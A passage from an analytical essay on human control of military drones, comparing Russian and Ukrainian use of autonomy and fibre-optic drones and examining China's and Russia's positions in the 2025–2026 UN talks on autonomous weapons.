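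### Keeping the operator connected by cable

Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which defeat jamming without giving the machine more to decide. The drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures, so a radio jammer has no signal to block. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if he has made a mistake.

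According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia and Ukraine both had trouble using machine learning in front-line drones in 2024 and early 2025, and both built more fibre-optic drones instead. For a time, these drones were the most reliable way to resist jamming, and they kept an operator in control.

This was a practical choice and could easily be reversed. The cable adds weight and cost, limits the drone's range, and can snag or break. Each drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight. An army that chose fibre because software kept missing its targets has a reason to switch when the software improves.

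The choice might depend on what an army lacks. For example, suppose jamming is heavy and each pilot can fly two missions an hour (an invented figure).

| Type of drone | Cost | Chance of a hit | Cost per hit | Hits per pilot-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Radio control throughout | $500 | 20% | $2,500 | 0.4 |
| Radio control with terminal autonomy | $600 | 40% | $1,500 | 0.8 |
| Fibre-optic | $1,000 | 50% | $2,000 | 1.0 |
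| Fully autonomous | $3,000 | 20% | $15,000 | No pilot |

On these figures, an army short of money would choose drones with terminal autonomy, and an army with few pilots would choose fibre-optic drones. A fully autonomous drone makes sense only when no pilots are available or no control link can reach the target. But if its cost fell to $1,500 and its chance of a hit rose to 60 per cent, it would cost no more per hit than an ordinary radio-controlled drone and would need no pilot.

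None of these calculations involves the government's trust in its pilots, and the evidence from Russia can also be explained without it. The HUR linked the V2U's unusual navigation to jamming. CSIS had already identified Russia's dependence on pilots as an obstacle to using more drones, so the army has a reason to automate even if every pilot is loyal.

A command that distrusts its own units might even prefer fibre-optic drones to fully autonomous ones. A fibre-optic drone sends back pictures until it hits something, so headquarters can check whether a unit has invented a success. A V2U without a link sends back nothing. If its launch crew claimed to have destroyed a tank, their commander would need another drone to check. The table does not include this drawback of full autonomy.

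Russia has enormously expanded its force of human drone pilots during the war, even though a Kremlin that feared refusals might prefer drones without pilots. The studies of Russia's drones do not describe refusal to attack as a problem that automation was supposed to solve.

### Ukrainian drones under the same jamming

Ukraine is a useful comparison because it is a democracy, its leaders have little reason to fear a coup, and its drones face the same kind of jamming as Russia's. If authoritarian distrust were the main reason for autonomy, we would expect Russia to have automated its drones and Ukraine to have kept its operators in control.

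The two militaries have developed in much the same way. Both use terminal autonomy, both have built large numbers of fibre-optic drones, and both want to put fewer soldiers at risk. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, found that Ukraine had made significant progress in partial autonomy, especially in the air. Fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration, and human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack.

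The V2U may mark a real difference between the two countries, since CSIS describes no comparable Ukrainian weapon in that study. But in October 2023 New Scientist reported a Ukrainian company's statement that its Saker Scout drones had already attacked targets without an operator, though only on a small scale. Ukraine may also have moved further toward autonomous attacks since March 2025, because it still faces jamming and a shortage of soldiers.

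Regime type is one of several possible explanations for the cases where Russia does seem readier to remove the operator. CSIS notes that Russia has continued to develop and use the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused. An elected government might face more criticism at home for such deaths. But Ukraine would have reasons to be careful under any form of government. Most of its drones fly over Ukrainian land where its own citizens live, and it depends on foreign supporters who might object to indiscriminate weapons.

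The comparison suggests that jamming and a shortage of pilots are enough to push an army towards autonomy, whoever governs the country. Regime type may affect how many mistakes a government will tolerate once its army has adopted autonomy, but one war between two countries is too little evidence to measure that effect.

### Civilians struck by drones with operators

OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the V2U's victims include people at markets, but this machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents is a weak source. CSIS's finding that the drone has caused civilian casualties is firmer. Neither source establishes whether the software mistook civilians for soldiers or whether the people who launched the drone cared about the difference.

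In and around the city of Kherson, Russian operators have also used hand-flown drones with live video to chase and attack pedestrians, cyclists, cars and ambulances. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in May 2025 that these attacks were deliberate and amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The operators could see their victims and were able to understand, judge and stop each attack, and they used that control to kill civilians.

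A drone operator's judgement protects people only if he wants to spare them or his commanders will punish him for killing them. A rule that every drone must have an operator would therefore protect few people in Kherson unless someone also enforced the laws of war. It might still prevent some deaths elsewhere, because an operator who means to hit a tank can notice that his drone is heading for a bus.

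Keeping a human in control could also make crimes easier to prove. The commission relied partly on video from the drones, which had circulated on Russian Telegram channels. If a drone with no link to an operator attacks a market, there may be no such video, and investigators would have to work out from the wreckage whether anyone intended the attack.

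## What China and Russia accept in negotiations on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. China and Russia both say in the talks that people must stay in control of lethal force. China supports a treaty in principle, while Russia opposes one.

A government's statements to foreigners are weak evidence of its motives. But negotiators have to propose or reject particular rules, and the details of their positions show which weapons their governments want to keep.

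### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China takes what diplomats call a two-tier position. It would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest so that people have "appropriate" involvement in their use. In a 2022 working paper it gave five criteria for an unacceptable weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article published by a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, stresses that a weapon must meet all five:

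- **Lethality:** it can kill.
- **Full autonomy:** nobody can intervene while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effects:** it kills without regard to who or what the target is.
- **Uncontrolled evolution:** it keeps learning and acquires abilities that people did not expect.

Imagine a loitering munition that circles over a town, picks out vehicles with its own software and dives on them. The software cannot tell an army lorry from a bus, and it keeps changing how it recognises targets during the flight. Headquarters can call the munition back by radio. Because somebody can stop it, the munition fails the termination criterion and escapes the ban, even if nobody at headquarters is watching what it attacks. (A lawyer might add that recalling a weapon is a way of intervening, so it isn't fully autonomous either.)

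Jamming widens this exception. If a weapon counts as stoppable because it has a radio receiver, it remains legal even when enemy jamming makes the receiver useless.

Removing the receiver would not necessarily bring a weapon under the ban. China's ASN-301 attacks radars, so it does not kill indiscriminately in the sense China seems to mean, and nothing suggests that it learns in flight. The Russian V2U drone probably would not be banned either, because it too shows no sign of learning in flight, even if Ukrainian investigators are right that some versions have no link to an operator.

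Requiring all the criteria together therefore narrows the ban considerably. Five characteristics that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, of which China would ban one. A rule against lethal weapons with at least one of the other four characteristics would ban 15. Some combinations make little sense in practice, since a weapon nobody can intervene in is also one nobody can stop, but the difference in scope is still large.

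China would ban a weapon only if it kills at random, changes in ways its makers did not foresee and cannot be switched off. Any competent general would gladly give up such a weapon, not only a ruler who fears force he did not order.

For all other weapons, China has not explained how much human involvement is "appropriate". Its delegates say autonomous weapons must always be under human control, but according to the Lieber Institute article, their position is closer to having a human on the loop than to requiring a person to approve each attack. The article also warns that the less a person has to do, the harder it is to decide who is responsible when a weapon kills civilians.

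### A treaty when conditions are mature

In October 2025 China told the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, that it supported negotiating a legally binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". It meant that states should first agree on what an autonomous weapon is and which ones the agreement would cover. The talks under the convention require consensus, so China can help decide when that has happened.

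On 6 November 2025, 156 states on the committee voted for a resolution urging negotiators to finish drafting the elements of an agreement. China abstained, and Russia and the United States voted against. A year later the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained again. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as one of "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

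The Chinese defence ministry sounds firmer when it talks about the United States. In 2026 its spokesman Jiang Bin said that letting algorithms determine life and death could erode accountability in war. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had asked American companies to give the military unrestricted access to their AI. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, he also said that AI weapons should always operate under human control and offered to work through the UN on global rules. He set no specific limit on Chinese weapons.

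### Russia's case against new rules

Russia's position has hardened during the talks. In 2017 its delegation accepted that the concept of meaningful human control might be useful. By 2018 it worried that other states would misuse it for political purposes, and in 2019 it called such standards purely subjective and unrelated to law. Over those years Russia opposed a treaty, a new protocol to the convention, a political declaration and even a code of conduct.

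Russian delegates argued that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so it was too early to regulate them. They added that existing law would cover such weapons if they appeared, meaning the rules that require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions in attack, and each state's duty to review the legality of its new weapons. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons could protect civilians, because machines do not get tired or frightened.

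Russia accepts that people must control these weapons, but says each state should decide how. In a 2021 paper to the talks, it argued that a person can control a machine effectively without operating it directly. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists the methods Russia considers sufficient. Designers can make a weapon reliable and give it a way to shut down. Commanders can limit the types of target, the area, the time and the scale of an attack. Armies can test weapons, train operators and check production quality.

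Most of these methods take effect before anyone launches the weapon. In Russia's view, a commander can exercise control by planning the mission and keeping the authority to abort it, without following each attack. The person who assigns the mission and orders its execution is responsible for the result. This amounts to central control and does not require an operator's judgement.

Russia's position may have several motives that don't involve a ruler's fear of his own army. A wish for status may explain part of it. Russia has complained that groups of states want to divide weapons into good and bad ones to suit their own politics, and it made a similar complaint about the treaty banning cluster munitions. Russia also lagged behind the United States and China in military AI. That might have given it a reason to favour limits on everyone, though a government that is behind may also oppose limits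 because it wants the freedom to catch up or doubts that its rivals would obey them.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's expert group spent its 2025 sessions refining a draft of possible rules, and that September 39 states asked to begin negotiations based on it. China entered 2026 without new proposals. The group did not settle whether to negotiate in its 2026 sessions, which left the question to the convention's review conference, held every five years.

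Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Straits Times reports that Russia objected to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, taking part in the debate. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* gives a milder version, in which Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session and no other state supported the demand. Campaigners suspected that Russia hoped to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. Delegates had to hold much of the week's discussion behind closed doors.

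Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States instead proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

One draft would have launched negotiations on a protocol that mostly wrote down how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with further rules where appropriate. Russia says existing law is sufficient, so the part on existing law might have suited it. Yet HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* quotes an unnamed diplomat as saying that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. The diplomat did not name the delegation, but the report blames Russia in particular for slowing the talks.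 Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

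This is close to what the Lieber Institute article on Russia predicted in April, that Moscow would accept only non-binding recommendations or more expert talks. The new mandate goes slightly further because it requires the experts to work on an agreement, though Russia can still block whatever they produce.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

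Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His other descriptions were narrower. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

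Chinese accounts are vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI and drug controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Without an agreed text, it is hard to tell whether Xi accepted a rule or only a general principle.

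If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a rule about who starts a major operation is about central control, so Xi could follow it and still let drones choose their own targets.

### An interest in control, cheap talk or room for autonomy

Two of the five criteria describe weapons a ruler should fear, one that he cannot stop and one that changes by itself. Chinese officials have evidently thought about losing control, but they have not made either danger sufficient for a ban. If China's position came mainly from a ruler's interest in control, China should want to ban every weapon that nobody can stop, since such a weapon endangers its owner even if it attacks only soldiers.

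China's statements could also be insincere and intended to restrain its rivals, but the ban it proposes would hardly restrain the Pentagon, which has no more use than the PLA for a weapon that meets all five criteria. Jiang's remarks do put some pressure on Washington, and China can promise to support a future treaty while Russia and the United States make one unlikely. China's position improves its reputation but does not weaken its rival, and Russia's position does not improve even its reputation.

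A wish to keep supervised autonomy legal better explains what China and Russia do. China's criteria allow any weapon that someone can recall, and Russia's methods of control allow a commander to plan an attack without watching it. Both would have reason to resist a definition of human control that required an operator to judge every target.

Autocracies are not the only states that want autonomous weapons to be legal. The United States and Israel voted with Russia in 2026. A ruler who wants these weapons to be legal may also want to control who can release them.

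Few of these commitments would require either government to change what it does. China would give up a weapon that it has no reason to build, and its support for a treaty requires nothing of it until it accepts that conditions are mature. Xi already wants to decide on major operations himself. Existing law would restrict Russia considerably if its drone crews obeyed it in Kherson, but Russia was bound by that law before the talks began, so repeating its support adds no new obligation.

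Weapon reviews could put a government at a disadvantage if they led it to reject useful weapons. But each state reviews its own weapons, and the Lieber Institute article notes that China reveals very little about how it does so. Accepting the new two-year mandate may have a small drawback, since an agreed draft would make later refusals more embarrassing.

Russia has accepted diplomatic isolation to refuse new rules, voting with a handful of states and holding up a conference over a demand that nobody else supported. This suggests that it values its freedom to develop autonomous weapons, or at least its right to decide for itself, and is not evidence of restraint.

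### Agreements a ruler might want to keep

A ruler who wants central control has his own reasons to accept a rule requiring a recall function on every long-range autonomous weapon. If a crisis ends while his drones are in the air, he will want to bring them back. But the enemy may jam the recall signal or learn to imitate it.

A timer would avoid this problem because it needs no signal. States could require a drone to end its mission after ten minutes without contact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would then stop within about 17 kilometres of where it lost contact. The rule would reduce the military value of drones like the V2U, which are useful partly because they can keep searching without a link. Accepting the timer anyway would be better evidence of an interest in control than any statement either country has made so far.

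States could also limit attacks that commanders authorise in advance. For example, an order might allow up to 50 launches, only against warships, in one strip of sea for six hours, and only the high command could renew it. Russia already accepts limits on area, time, targets and scale as ways to exercise control, but it has consistently refused to accept common minimum limits instead of choosing its own.

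Negotiators could test China's position by separating its five criteria. They might propose banning any lethal weapon that nobody can stop, or any that keeps learning after its release, whether or not it meets the other criteria. A ruler worried about losing control should favor both bans. If China refused them, a wish to keep room for autonomy would seem to explain its position better than a fear of losing control, although it might also refuse because it feared that its rivals would cheat.

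The US-China alert channel already serves an interest in keeping control of lethal force. Suppose a Chinese autonomous patrol boat sinks an American vessel by mistake. Xi would want to tell Washington quickly that he had not ordered the attack and was recalling the other boats. The Americans might not believe him, but his message could be more credible if both sides had already used the channel for smaller accidents.

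### Civilians and inspectors

Even a strict version of these rules could leave civilians in danger, because nobody would have to look at a target before the attack. A ruler might want to prevent a mistaken attack on a powerful neighbour's fishing boat, but he would have less reason to care if the boat belonged to people who could not retaliate.

Protecting those people may require operators to use their judgement, and a ruler who distrusts his officers has reason to dislike that. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, which a ruler might want for a crackdown. The convention does not cover riots and similar internal disturbances, so a new protocol to it would probably not restrict these weapons in those situations.

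A ruler's interest in accountability also differs from a victim's. He wants records that show which officer released a weapon without permission, so that he can punish that officer. He has little reason to give such records to a foreign court, especially if they show that he approved the attack himself.

A ruler who fears a coup would find outside inspection even harder to accept. To confirm that a weapon obeys a recall signal or stops when its timer runs out, inspectors would have to examine its software, and they might learn how to forge the signal or disable the weapon. They might also learn who holds the launch codes, which he would want to hide from his own generals as well as from foreigners. Democracies have military secrets too, but their leaders usually have less to fear if their generals know who holds the codes.

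The results of an inspection could soon be out of date, since engineers could change the software the next day. The easiest limits to check would be those a rival can observe from outside, such as a minimum distance between autonomous boats and another country's ships. China and the United States could monitor that distance with their existing radar and satellites, though neither could tell from afar whether a remote operator was watching a boat's camera.
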